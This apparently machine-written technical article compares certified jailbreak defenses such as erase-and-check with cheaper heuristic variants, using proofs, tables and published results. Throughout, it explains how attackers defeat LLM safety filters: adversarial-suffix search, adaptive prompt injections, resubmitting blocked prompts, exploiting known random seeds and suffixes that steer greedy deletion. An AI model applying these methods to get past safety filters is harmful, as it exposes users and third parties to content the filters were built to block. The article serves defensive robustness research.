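# What is lost when certified defenses are approximated by cheaper heuristic variants

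## What a certified defense promises and what a tested defense shows

A certified defense protects a machine-learning model against hostile inputs and comes with a mathematical proof, called a certificate or guarantee. The proof establishes that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most published defenses rely instead on tests in which their designers attack them and report how often the attacks fail.

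Certificates take a lot of computation, so researchers who design a certified defense sometimes add faster versions that check a random sample of the cases, search them greedily, or estimate a number that the proof needs exactly. The original proof does not apply to these heuristic variants, and the evidence for them is again a set of tests. How much is lost depends on what the proof established and how well tests can substitute for it.

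### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and threat models

A deliberate change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier name the wrong object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. For images, researchers usually require the distance between the original $x$ and the altered image $x'$ to be no more than a bound $\epsilon$. One common distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this distance, $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker shift each value by at most eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another common distance, $\ell_2$, is the straight-line distance over all pixels.

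Language models have a similar weakness to jailbreak prompts, which make a model fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions. The model refuses the plain request but complies when a short string of unrelated words follows it. A search algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds such strings automatically. With strings of only 20 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), it succeeds up to 84 percent of the time against models such as GPT-3.5. An attacker doesn't have to hide these strings from a human reader, so a defender limits the number of added tokens rather than their visibility. In a related attack, prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model processes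 for its user.

No defense withstands an attacker who may do anything. Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone who flips bits in the network's weights. A claim about a defense therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can query. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Researchers usually assume, as in cryptography, that the attacker knows how the defense works and lacks at most some replaceable secret, such as a fresh random draw. Critics must also work within the threat model, because an attack that exceeds the stated bound does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defense has little practical use.

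### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack stays the same whatever defense it is tested against. It may be a list of old jailbreak prompts or a standard attack program with its usual settings. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes typical text benchmarks as fixing the attack strings before the defense is deployed. The designer of an adaptive attack knows how the defense works and targets all of it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the non-adaptive attacker shows a web-browsing agent a fixed default pop-up, while the adaptive attacker revises the pop-up for each defense.

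The difference can be very large. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense for image classifiers, feeds the model noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several internal layers through an operation named CrossMax. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. AutoAttack, a standard attack package, reduced accuracy from 88.9 to 61.8 percent, and an attack adapted to the defense reduced it to about 11 percent. Such attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's error fastest. CrossMax and the random noise had made that direction useless without removing the adversarial examples themselves. The adapted attack therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found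 adversarial examples for that simpler model, transferred them to the real one, and averaged gradients over many random draws. It also ran longer and used a different error measure.

For text, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against it about 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A typical successful injection presented the malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's task, and repeating the user's request does not counter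 that.

Even an adaptive test is only as good as the person who designs it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose designers had, in almost every case, already run attacks they considered adaptive.

### Two bounds on robustness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack shows a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound.

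An input is robust if the model answers it correctly and no change within the threat model makes the answer wrong. If a certificate covers 70 of 100 inputs and the best available attack defeats 10, then at least 70 and at most 90 are robust. The remaining 20 are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them. Without the certificate, the same attack results would show only that at most 90 are robust.

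| | Proved robust | Undecided | Shown vulnerable | True robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| Without it | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 to 90 |

A heuristic variant gives up the lower end of the range. Its worst-case floor, the success rate it provably cannot fall below, drops from 70 to 0. The variant may be just as robust as the certified procedure, and its true figure may be 90, but nothing rules out a much lower one. A better attack can only move the upper end down.

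Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, describe attack and verification as approaches to the same quantity from two sides, one an overestimate and the other an underestimate. The relation also appears upside down in the literature. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as an inequality about loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

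$$L_{\text{attack}} \le L_{\text{worst case}} \le L_{\text{proof}}$$

Higher loss means lower robustness, so the attack's lower bound on loss is an upper bound on robustness. It is good practice to publish both the upper and lower bounds on robustness. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for networks trained for certification, reports natural accuracy (on unaltered inputs), certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a robustness proof) and accuracy under strong attacks.

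In practice, the range of possible worst-case accuracies can be fairly narrow. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, that was right on 67 percent of unaltered images. For 49 percent of images, they could certify the correct answer against any change of $\ell_2$ size below 0.5. Even without running an attack, we know that accuracy under the worst such change lies between roughly 49 and 67 percent, because leaving an image unaltered is one of the allowed changes.

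Random testing does not supply the missing lower bound. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker searches for the failing case instead of sampling at random.

### Soundness

A lower bound is useful only if the method that produces it is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, apart from any stated failure probability. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, contrast soundness with completeness. A complete verifier (a program that checks whether a network has some property) confirms the property whenever it is true. A program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, because a robust input has none, but it is unsound because the search can miss one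 that exists. Treating a failed attack as a guarantee is unsound for the same reason. Most certification methods are sound but incomplete. As Cohen and colleagues point out, they may decline to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks on which a failed attack is known to be misleading. They trained 26 networks to resist attack in general but to answer wrongly at specific planted points, then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples. Any verifier that certifies one of the affected inputs has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Such bugs are hard to catch without planted errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a report on a verification contest, notes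 that a claim of verification is difficult to judge when no competing verifier can falsify it.

Upper bounds can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues corrected the first version of their attack on the image defense because a programming error had allowed changes ten times larger than the threat model permitted.

### The five parts of a certificate

A shortcut can damage one part of a certificate without affecting the others, so it helps to check five parts separately: the property it guarantees, the exact program it applies to, the attacks it covers, the premises it depends on, and the probability that it is wrong.

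The certified property is often narrower than the word "robust" suggests. For image classifiers, a certificate usually guarantees that the answer stays the same within some distance of the input, called the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a stable answer need not be correct. An adversarial image can have a certified radius, and a classifier that gives every input the same answer would be certified on every input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires a test set with known labels and can't be done for a new input in use. A shortcut changes the property when it produces a related quantity, such as an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of a distance within which there is provably none.

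A certified defense's guarantee depends on the exact program that runs, including its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network's real-number mathematics need not hold for the computer that runs it, because computers round. In double precision, rounding downward, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Using such differences, they built networks that pass a verifier's analysis but behave incorrectly on particular hardware or software. Heuristic variants differ from the certified program much more obviously. A checking procedure that skips some of its checks is a different program, and the theorem about the original does not cover it.

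A certificate covers only a specified set of attacks, so one for small pixel changes does not extend to a rotated picture. A shortcut that covers fewer attacks can be harmless if its designer reports the reduced coverage. For example, Kumar and colleagues' defense, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe, on what remains. Deleting up to 10 tokens from the end instead of up to 20 roughly halves the work, and the proof still holds for suffixes of up to 10 tokens. Users overstate the guarantee if they quote it for a whole set of attacks when the procedure examines only part of that set.

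A premise is a condition that a theorem assumes without proving. Erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch an altered harmful prompt only if the safety filter flags the original. The language model Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92 percent of a test set of harmful prompts, so the guarantee does not cover the other 8 percent. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes far less. It concerns a smoothed classifier, which returns the most common answer over many randomly altered copies of an input, and it holds for any underlying classifier, given bounds on how often each answer occurs. Shortcuts tend to add premises, for instance that a handful of sampled points includes the worst one. The theorem is then still true, but its user cannot know whether it applies.

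Finally, the guarantee has some probability of error. Cohen and colleagues accepted a chance of at most 0.1 percent per image that the certified radius was too large, which allows an average of at most 0.5 false certificates across the 500 ImageNet images they examined. They estimated the frequencies from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Using fewer copies preserves the guarantee if the smaller number is accounted for, but the calculation then returns a smaller radius or none. Treating the observed frequencies as the true ones breaks the guarantee, because the probability of a false certificate is then unknown.

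A shortcut in training does not make a certificate unsound if a sound verifier checks the finished network, because the verifier's result does not depend on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues describe methods that train a network using an unsound blend of attack results and proved bounds, then check it with a sound verifier.

### Deterministic, statistical and conditional guarantees

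A deterministic guarantee never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the bound. A statistical guarantee allows a small, stated chance of error over the method's own random draws, and in Li and colleagues' definition, that limit holds for any given input. A conditional guarantee holds if some premise is true. A certificate can be of more than one kind. Erase-and-check with DistilBERT, a small classifier that always gives the same prompt the same label, is deterministic and conditional. Using Llama 2 adds a statistical element because its labels vary from run to run. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimated its 92 percent figure from 60,000 random draws, with an error below one percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence.

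Certified accuracy accounts for the worst allowed change to each input, but it averages the results over a test set. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate an average but cannot establish a worst case. They add that proofs of this type apply only to a specific set of examples. The 92 percent therefore covers the worst allowed suffix for each harmful request tested, but it is only an average over those requests, and an attacker can still succeed without a suffix by finding a request that the filter misses in its plain form.

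### Why certificates are expensive

A proof has to account for every change the threat model allows, and there are many. Some methods check them all. In erase-and-check, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the suffix if the attacker can only add a suffix, but it grows like $n^d$ if the attacker can scatter $d$ tokens anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens.

There are too many possible combinations of pixel values to check one by one, so verifiers work with whole ranges. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could produce. The ranges widen as they pass through the layers, and by the end they may be too wide to prove anything. Tighter bounds require more computation. For a network of $l$ layers with $w$ units each, Li and colleagues put the computation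 at the order of $lw^2$ for simple intervals, $lw^3$ for some tighter relaxations, and up to $2^{lw}$ for exact verification. Exact verification is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Smoothing avoids reasoning about the network's interior but requires running the network many times. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain prediction with 100. Heuristic variants exist to avoid computation on this scale. Kumar and colleagues suggest that many practical applications may not need a certificate, and alongside erase-and-check they offer three faster procedures without one.

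## Erase-and-check and its three faster versions

Erase-and-check has an unusually short proof, so it is easy to see what each shortcut removes. Kumar and colleagues presented the method at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. Their three faster versions are RandEC, which checks a random sample of the erased prompts; GreedyEC, which deletes tokens one at a time according to a score; and GradEC, which uses a gradient to choose which tokens to delete.

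### The procedure and its proof

The defender first chooses a safety filter and a maximum erase length $d$. In the simplest mode, which guards against a suffix added to the end of a request, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Do the same with the last two tokens deleted, the last three, and so on up to the last $d$.
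3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, label the prompt harmful. Otherwise label it safe.

Suppose an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the erased versions drops exactly the last $|\alpha|$ tokens, which leaves $P$, so if the filter flags $P$, the procedure flags $P+\alpha$. In the paper's illustration, six nonsense words follow a request and $d$ is 10, so the sixth erased version is the original request. The seventh to tenth versions cut into the request and are unnecessary for the proof.

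To allow for filters such as Llama 2, whose labels vary, Kumar and colleagues state the theorem in terms of averages. Count "harmful" as 1 and "safe" as 0, and draw requests from a distribution $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for every } |\alpha| \le d.$$

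Because the suffix does not appear on the right-hand side, a defender can calculate the certified accuracy by running the filter on harmful requests with no adversarial suffix attached. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover all of them.

The procedure labels a prompt harmful if the filter flags even one version. Kumar and colleagues compare this rule with a majority vote over the same erased versions, which is closer to how smoothed classifiers work. A suffix of $|\alpha|$ tokens creates $|\alpha|$ new versions, and in the worst case the filter labels all of them safe. A majority vote therefore cannot certify suffixes longer than $d/2$, or 10 tokens when $d$ is 20. The one-flag rule can certify suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but its guarantee depends on checking the version that equals $P$. If a shortcut skips that version,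 the theorem does not guarantee that the filter will flag any other.

### Certified accuracy and false alarms

Llama 2's 92 percent comes from tests on AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues trained and validated DistilBERT on 400 of these requests, and the classifier flagged all of the remaining 120. With no misses in 120, the true miss rate on requests from the same source could still be as high as about 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

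These two figures hold for every erase length and every mode, because they depend only on how the filter handles plain requests. The running time and the risk of a false alarm grow with the number of checks, since each extra version of a safe prompt gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. To limit false alarms, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT to accept erased versions of safe prompts. They did not train it on erased harmful prompts, because a piece of a harmful request may be harmless. In suffix mode, with up to 30 tokens erased, Llama 2 labeled more than 97 percent of safe prompts correctly and DistilBERT more than 98 percent.

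Those safe prompts were easy ones. Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write them, and a typical example asks about the life of Marie Curie. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test using XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The increase in false alarms depended on the models involved. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.0 percent of the harmless questions without erase-and-check and 46.8 percent with it, while Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose only from 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

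### Suffix, insertion and infusion

An attacker may also add tokens elsewhere. In insertion mode, the added tokens form one block anywhere in the request, so the procedure tries deleting each contiguous block of up to $d$ tokens. In infusion mode, the attacker can scatter the tokens, so the procedure tries deleting each possible subset of up to $d$ tokens. The same proof works in both modes because one of the deletions removes exactly the added tokens and leaves $P$.

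The amount of work varies. Harmful requests in AdvBench average about 15 tokens, so a request with 20 added tokens has about 35. The last column of this table gives the number of filter runs for a prompt of that length when $d$ is 20.

| Mode | Where the added tokens may be | Growth in checks | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | $d$ | 21 |
| Insertion | In one block anywhere | $nd$ | 511 |
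| Infusion | Anywhere, separately | $n^d$ | About 29 billion |

Even at one millisecond per run, the infusion check would take 11 months for this one prompt. If the attacker can use $k$ separate blocks, the number of checks is on the order of $(nd)^k$, more than for insertion but fewer than for infusion.

Kumar and colleagues timed erase-and-check on safe prompts, which average about 14 tokens, using DistilBERT on one A100 graphics processor. In infusion mode, the average time rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasures to 0.32 seconds with up to two, 4.59 with up to four and 28.11 with up to six. Insertion mode took 0.28 seconds at an erase length of 10 and 0.30 seconds at both 20 and 30. The time levels off because the prompts are short. A 14-token prompt has only 105 contiguous blocks, and 95 of them contain 10 tokens or fewer. Attacked prompts are longer and need more checks. Llama 2 was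 up to 40 times slower in insertion mode, and they tested it only up to an erase length of 12 in that mode and three tokens in infusion mode.

Kumar et al. knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, but included infusion to show that their proof would cover such an attack. A faster procedure would help most with infusion.

### The attack used in the tests

Kumar and colleagues tested the faster versions with the Greedy Coordinate Gradient search from the previous section, adapted to attack the DistilBERT filter instead of a text-generating model. The search starts by adding dummy tokens after a harmful request. It computes which replacement tokens would most reduce the filter's error for the label "safe", tries a batch of single replacements at random positions, and keeps the suffix with the highest score for "safe". After many repetitions, the filter accepts the harmful prompt.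 Adding twelve tokens was enough to reduce the filter's detection rate to zero.

The search optimizes only the filter's output on the complete attacked prompt. It does not take into account the erased versions, the random sample in RandEC, or the deletions made by GreedyEC and GradEC. It is therefore a static attack on those three procedures, although it is tailored to the filter they use. Each procedure starts with the check that the suffix was optimized to pass and adds others that the search did not include. All the published detection rates for the three versions come from this attack, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

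### RandEC: checking a random sample

RandEC follows the original procedure but runs the filter on only the full prompt and a random sample of the erased versions. The sampling ratio is the share of erased versions it checks. With a ratio of 0.3 and a maximum erase length of 20, it checks six erased versions instead of 20.

At a ratio of zero, RandEC runs the filter only on the full prompt, and it detected none of the harmful prompts with a 20-token suffix. At 0.3, it detected more than 90 percent of the attacked prompts and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. An earlier version of the paper reported detecting more than 90 percent at a ratio of 0.2.

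Kumar and colleagues claim no guarantee for RandEC, but a simple calculation yields a worst-case floor above zero. For a suffix of $\ell$ tokens, where $\ell$ is between 1 and 20, the decisive check is the one that erases exactly $\ell$ tokens. Six random draws out of 20 include it with probability $6/20 = 0.3$, and whenever they do, the filter receives the original request. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{RandEC flags } P+\alpha] \;\ge\; 0.3 \times \Pr[\text{filter flags } P].$$

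If the filter flags every plain harmful request, the guaranteed detection rate is at least 30 percent. Llama 2 flags 92 percent of them, which lowers the floor to 27.6 percent. Choosing the six erase lengths differently would not raise the floor, because the 20 lengths' probabilities of being chosen add up to six. At least one length therefore has a probability of 0.3 or less, and the attacker can use a suffix of that length.

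The floor also requires that the attacker cannot predict the draw. If a system reuses a random seed that the attacker knows, the attacker can pick a suffix length that RandEC will skip, and the floor falls to zero.

Fresh randomness also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting a blocked prompt. If each attempt gets through with probability 0.7, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$. Even if the defense detects 90 percent of attempts, at least one of three succeeds 27 percent of the time. Repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing against the complete procedure if the filter always gives the same answer.

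The guaranteed minimum rises only in proportion to the number of checks, so raising it to 95 percent takes 19 of the 20 checks and saves just one. Sampling suits smoothed classifiers better, because their certificates depend on the share of noisy copies that receive each answer, which a moderate sample can estimate. Erase-and-check has to find one particular version, which a sample may miss.

In infusion mode the floor almost disappears. A 20-token prompt has 60,459 different subsets of one to six tokens:

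$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\binom{20}{k} = 60{,}459.$$

If RandEC checks 1,000 of these subsets, it has a 1.7 percent chance of including the decisive one. An attacker who tries three times could then succeed at least once with a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

### Why RandEC performs far above its floor

The floor is calculated for the case where the filter would flag only one of the 20 erased versions. In the tests, it would probably have flagged many more. The search optimizes the suffix as a whole, so shortening the suffix often stops it from working, and the filter then flags the prompt even though some added tokens remain. The next table gives the probability that six versions chosen at random from the 20 include at least one that the filter would flag.

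| Versions the filter would flag, out of 20 | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

A detection rate just above 90 percent is what one would expect if about six of the 20 erased versions gave the attack away. (The number surely differs from prompt to prompt, so six is only a rough equivalent.)

An attacker who knows about RandEC would try to reduce that number. The attacker could use all 20 tokens, so that no erasure cuts into the request, and optimize the suffix so that the filter accepts the request followed by the suffix's first token, its first two tokens, and so on up to all 20. Each step of the search would then add up 20 errors instead of using one, which takes roughly 20 times the computation. Reaching the floor would require a first token that fools the filter by itself, and many requests may have no such token. Nobody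 has proved that there is none, so for a filter that flags every plain request, RandEC's true worst-case detection rate lies somewhere between 30 percent and the measured rate.

### GreedyEC: deleting by score

GreedyEC uses the filter's scores as well as its labels. DistilBERT gives each text a score for "harmful" and a score for "safe" that add up to 1, and it labels the text harmful if the harmful score is the larger. GreedyEC proceeds as follows:

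1. If the filter already labels the whole prompt harmful, stop and label it harmful.
2. Delete each token in turn, putting it back before deleting the next, and score every shortened prompt.
3. Keep the shortened prompt with the highest harmful score. If that score exceeds the safe score, stop and label the original prompt harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened prompt for a fixed number of iterations. If none of them produces a flag, label the prompt safe.

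The idea is that the added tokens hold the harmful score down, so deleting them should raise it most. After nine iterations, Kumar and colleagues detected more than 94 percent of attacked prompts, in less than 0.06 seconds each. They wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of safe prompts.

Nine iterations delete at most nine tokens, so at least 11 tokens of a 20-token suffix remain, and GreedyEC never runs the filter on the original request. It detected those attacks only because the filter classified the prompt as harmful once part of the suffix was deleted. The proof relies on one erased version being equal to $P$, which never happened for the longest suffixes.

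More iterations would not restore the guarantee. For example, an attacker might add "x y" to the two-token request "a b". The filter flags any text with a harmful score above 0.5, and its scores are as follows.

| Text | How it arises | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| a b x y | The attacked prompt | 0.10 |
| b x y | Delete a | 0.45 |
| a x y | Delete b | 0.30 |
| a b y | Delete x | 0.20 |
| a b x | Delete y | 0.20 |
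| a b | Delete x and y | 0.90 |

GreedyEC deletes "a" because that gives the highest score, leaving "b x y". It never restores a deleted token, so it can no longer reach "a b". If no text without "a" scores above 0.5, it labels the prompt safe however long it runs. Erase-and-check with $d = 2$ tests "a b x" and then "a b", and flags the prompt. RandEC, if it checked only one of those two texts at random, would flag the prompt half the time.

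The scores are invented, and DistilBERT may rarely behave like this, but the example shows that no floor above zero can hold for every filter, even among filters that flag every plain request. A proof for GreedyEC would need an extra premise, for instance that the highest-scoring deletion always removes an added token while any remain. GreedyEC would then reach $P$ after $|\alpha|$ iterations. But the attacker chooses the added tokens and so can influence whether the premise holds. An attacker with access to the filter could search for a suffix that makes deleting the request's own words score highest. GreedyEC is also deterministic, so a prompt that gets past it once gets past it every time, and other people can reuse it.

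### GradEC: searching with gradients

Kumar and colleagues point out that erase-and-check amounts to an exhaustive search. Each token $i$ has a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the token is kept and 0 if it is erased. The procedure looks for a mask that leaves a text the filter flags. If any number of tokens can be erased, a 35-token prompt has $2^{35}$ masks, or about 34 billion.

GradEC replaces this search with one over continuous values, so that a mask value may be 0.7, for example. Inside the classifier, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and GradEC multiplies the embedding $\omega_i$ by $m_i$. A value of 0.7 thus turns a token down without removing it. The filter's output now changes smoothly with the mask, and its gradient indicates how to adjust all the values at once. GradEC minimizes

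$$\text{Loss}\big(\text{filter}(m_1\omega_1, \dots, m_n\omega_n),\ \text{harmful}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-m_i)^2.$$

The first term of GradEC's objective is a loss that is small when the filter's output favors "harmful". The second term is a penalty for erasing, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer sets, and it discourages the search from deleting more than it has to. Each mask value is a sigmoid of an underlying number divided by a temperature, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. GradEC lowers the temperature as it runs, which pushes the values toward 0 or 1.

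In each iteration, GradEC also rounds the mask to zeros and ones, replaces the erased tokens with a padding token that DistilBERT ignores, converts the result to text, and runs the filter on it. If the filter flags the text in any iteration, GradEC labels the prompt harmful. Otherwise, it labels the prompt safe.

GradEC can fail even when a suitable mask exists. Half an embedding does not correspond to any word, so the search can find a mixture that the filter classifies as harmful but that no actual text reproduces. Rounding can also undo the search's progress. If the search lowers the added tokens' mask values only to 0.6, they all round back up to 1, and the filter receives the original attacked prompt.

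The search can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes matters worse although a large change would help. Suppose two added tokens fool the filter unless both are mostly gone. Let $u$ and $v$ be the erased shares of the two tokens, $1 - m$ for each, and let the quantity to minimize be

$$1 - u^2v^2 + 0.1\,(u^2 + v^2).$$

The value is 1 with nothing erased and 0.2 with both tokens erased, so erasing both is better. But the value first rises, reaching 1.01 when each token is about 32 percent erased. If both tokens start out less erased than that, each small step that lowers the value restores them further. GradEC then keeps the complete attacked prompt, which the filter accepts.

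Kumar and colleagues reported a detection rate of 76 percent after 100 iterations, at less than 0.4 seconds per prompt. The earlier version of their paper reported more than 90 percent after six iterations. They trained the filter for five passes over the data in the earlier version and ten in the later one, and the two versions describe slightly different test attacks. It isn't clear which change accounts for the lower rate. The certified figure for DistilBERT was 100 percent in both versions.

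### Speed, false alarms and unknown attack modes

Kumar and colleagues argue for the faster versions on practical grounds, starting with speed. How much the added speed matters depends on the mode and the filter. These are the numbers of filter runs for the earlier 35-token prompt with a 20-token suffix:

| Procedure | Most filter runs | Required from the filter | Proved floor |
|---|---|---|---|
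| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 21 | Labels | 100% |
| RandEC, ratio 0.3 | 7 | Labels | 30% |
| GreedyEC, 9 iterations | 280 | Scores | None |
| GradEC, 100 iterations | 101, plus gradient steps | Gradients | None |

The floors assume a filter that flags every plain request. Against suffixes, RandEC saves two thirds of the filter runs. If seven runs take less than 0.03 seconds, the complete check should take less than about a tenth of a second, so the difference would matter in few applications. GreedyEC needs more filter runs than the certified check. GradEC's limit of 0.4 seconds is no better than the certified insertion check's 0.30 seconds, although the certified check was timed on shorter prompts without an attack.

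The case for speed is stronger with a slow filter such as Llama 2, where skipping two thirds of the runs saves significant time and money. RandEC can use any filter that returns a label, including a commercial model accessed through an interface, whereas GradEC needs access to the filter's internals. The case is strongest in infusion mode, where the complete check becomes impossible but GreedyEC's work grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt times the number of iterations. However, the published tests used only suffixes, for which the complete check takes little compute, so they provide little evidence of how the faster versions perform where they would be most useful.

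RandEC has a provable advantage on safe prompts. It checks only versions of a prompt that erase-and-check also checks, so with a deterministic filter it can raise a false alarm only where erase-and-check would too. This could matter for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, given the refusals that Mia and colleagues recorded, though they did not test RandEC. Kumar and colleagues add that RandEC approaches the certified procedure as the sampling ratio rises to 1, whereas GreedyEC does not necessarily do so with more iterations.

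GreedyEC loses some accuracy on safe prompts because it searches for the deletions that make a text appear most harmful. It wrongly flagged up to 4 percent of safe prompts, while the complete suffix check with DistilBERT wrongly flagged less than 2 percent.

GreedyEC and GradEC have an advantage when the defender doesn't know where an attacker will add tokens, because they can delete tokens from any position without changing any settings. Erase-and-check in suffix mode has no guarantee against a block of tokens in the middle of the request. However, the detection rates of GreedyEC and GradEC against attacks other than suffixes are unknown.

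### Later tests

Other researchers have tested the complete procedure. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran it with an erase length of 20 and a different filter, Llama Guard, against jailbreak prompts that attacks had found on undefended models. The most successful attack combined a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix, and still worked on 8 to 25 percent of the requests, depending on the model. They describe this kind of static test as possibly the simplest evaluation. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on a model behind erase-and-check. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited its suffix mode with fluent jailbreaks that contain no suffix to erase.

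None of these studies includes RandEC, GreedyEC or GradEC, and no adaptive test of any of the three appears to have been published as of December 2026. Their detection rates still come from the designers' own attack on the filter. A suffix optimized against the complete procedure could lower those rates by an unknown amount.

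## Why testing against existing attacks does not replace the proof

The case for a faster version of a certified defense usually has four steps:

1. The certified procedure defeats attacks through a known mechanism.
2. The faster version works through approximately the same mechanism.
3. In tests, the faster version stops the attacks that already exist.
4. The faster version is therefore nearly as safe as the certified one.

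Erase-and-check works through the deletion that restores the original request. Kumar and colleagues offer their faster versions for uses that may not need a certificate, and they do not take the fourth step. They also warn that robustness against one attack does not imply robustness against stronger ones. Their example is a filter that looks for gibberish, which catches the nonsense suffixes of early automated attacks but misses later attacks that use natural-looking text.

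The trouble lies in the word "approximately". Let $C$ be the certified procedure and $V$ the faster version. Tests estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim T}\,[\,V(x) \ne C(x)\,],$$

where $T$ is the collection of inputs that existing attacks produce. Safety depends on whether $V$ and $C$ disagree on any harmful input that the threat model allows. Even if they disagree on only one suffix in a billion, more than $10^{80}$ suffixes of 20 tokens defeat the faster version.

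The inputs in $T$ come from attacks on something else, such as the DistilBERT filter alone in the tests of RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, so nobody chose them to exploit the difference between $V$ and $C$. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that attackers who know about the faster version will do no better than attackers who don't. Researchers have tested this premise on other defenses for years, and it has usually been false.

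### A theorem about images and a test of a classifier

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, built an image defense around a theorem. Their attacker may change up to $t$ pixels to any values. Most of the information in a small natural image sits in a few frequency coefficients, which is why JPEG compression works. The defense alternates between estimating these coefficients and estimating the corruption. It subtracts its current guess at the corruption from the input and keeps the $k$ largest coefficients of what remains. It also rebuilds an image from its current coefficients, compares it with the input, and takes the $t$ pixels that differ most as its new guess at the corruption. After enough rounds, it passes the rebuilt image to a classifier trained on compressed images.

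The theorem limits how far the recovered coefficients can be from the $k$ largest coefficients of the original image. For an image of $n$ pixels, the distance is at most on the order of $\sqrt{kt/n}$ times the size of the discarded coefficients, whatever values the attacker chose. This guarantees a similar image but not the same label, and Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example might exist within the remaining distance.

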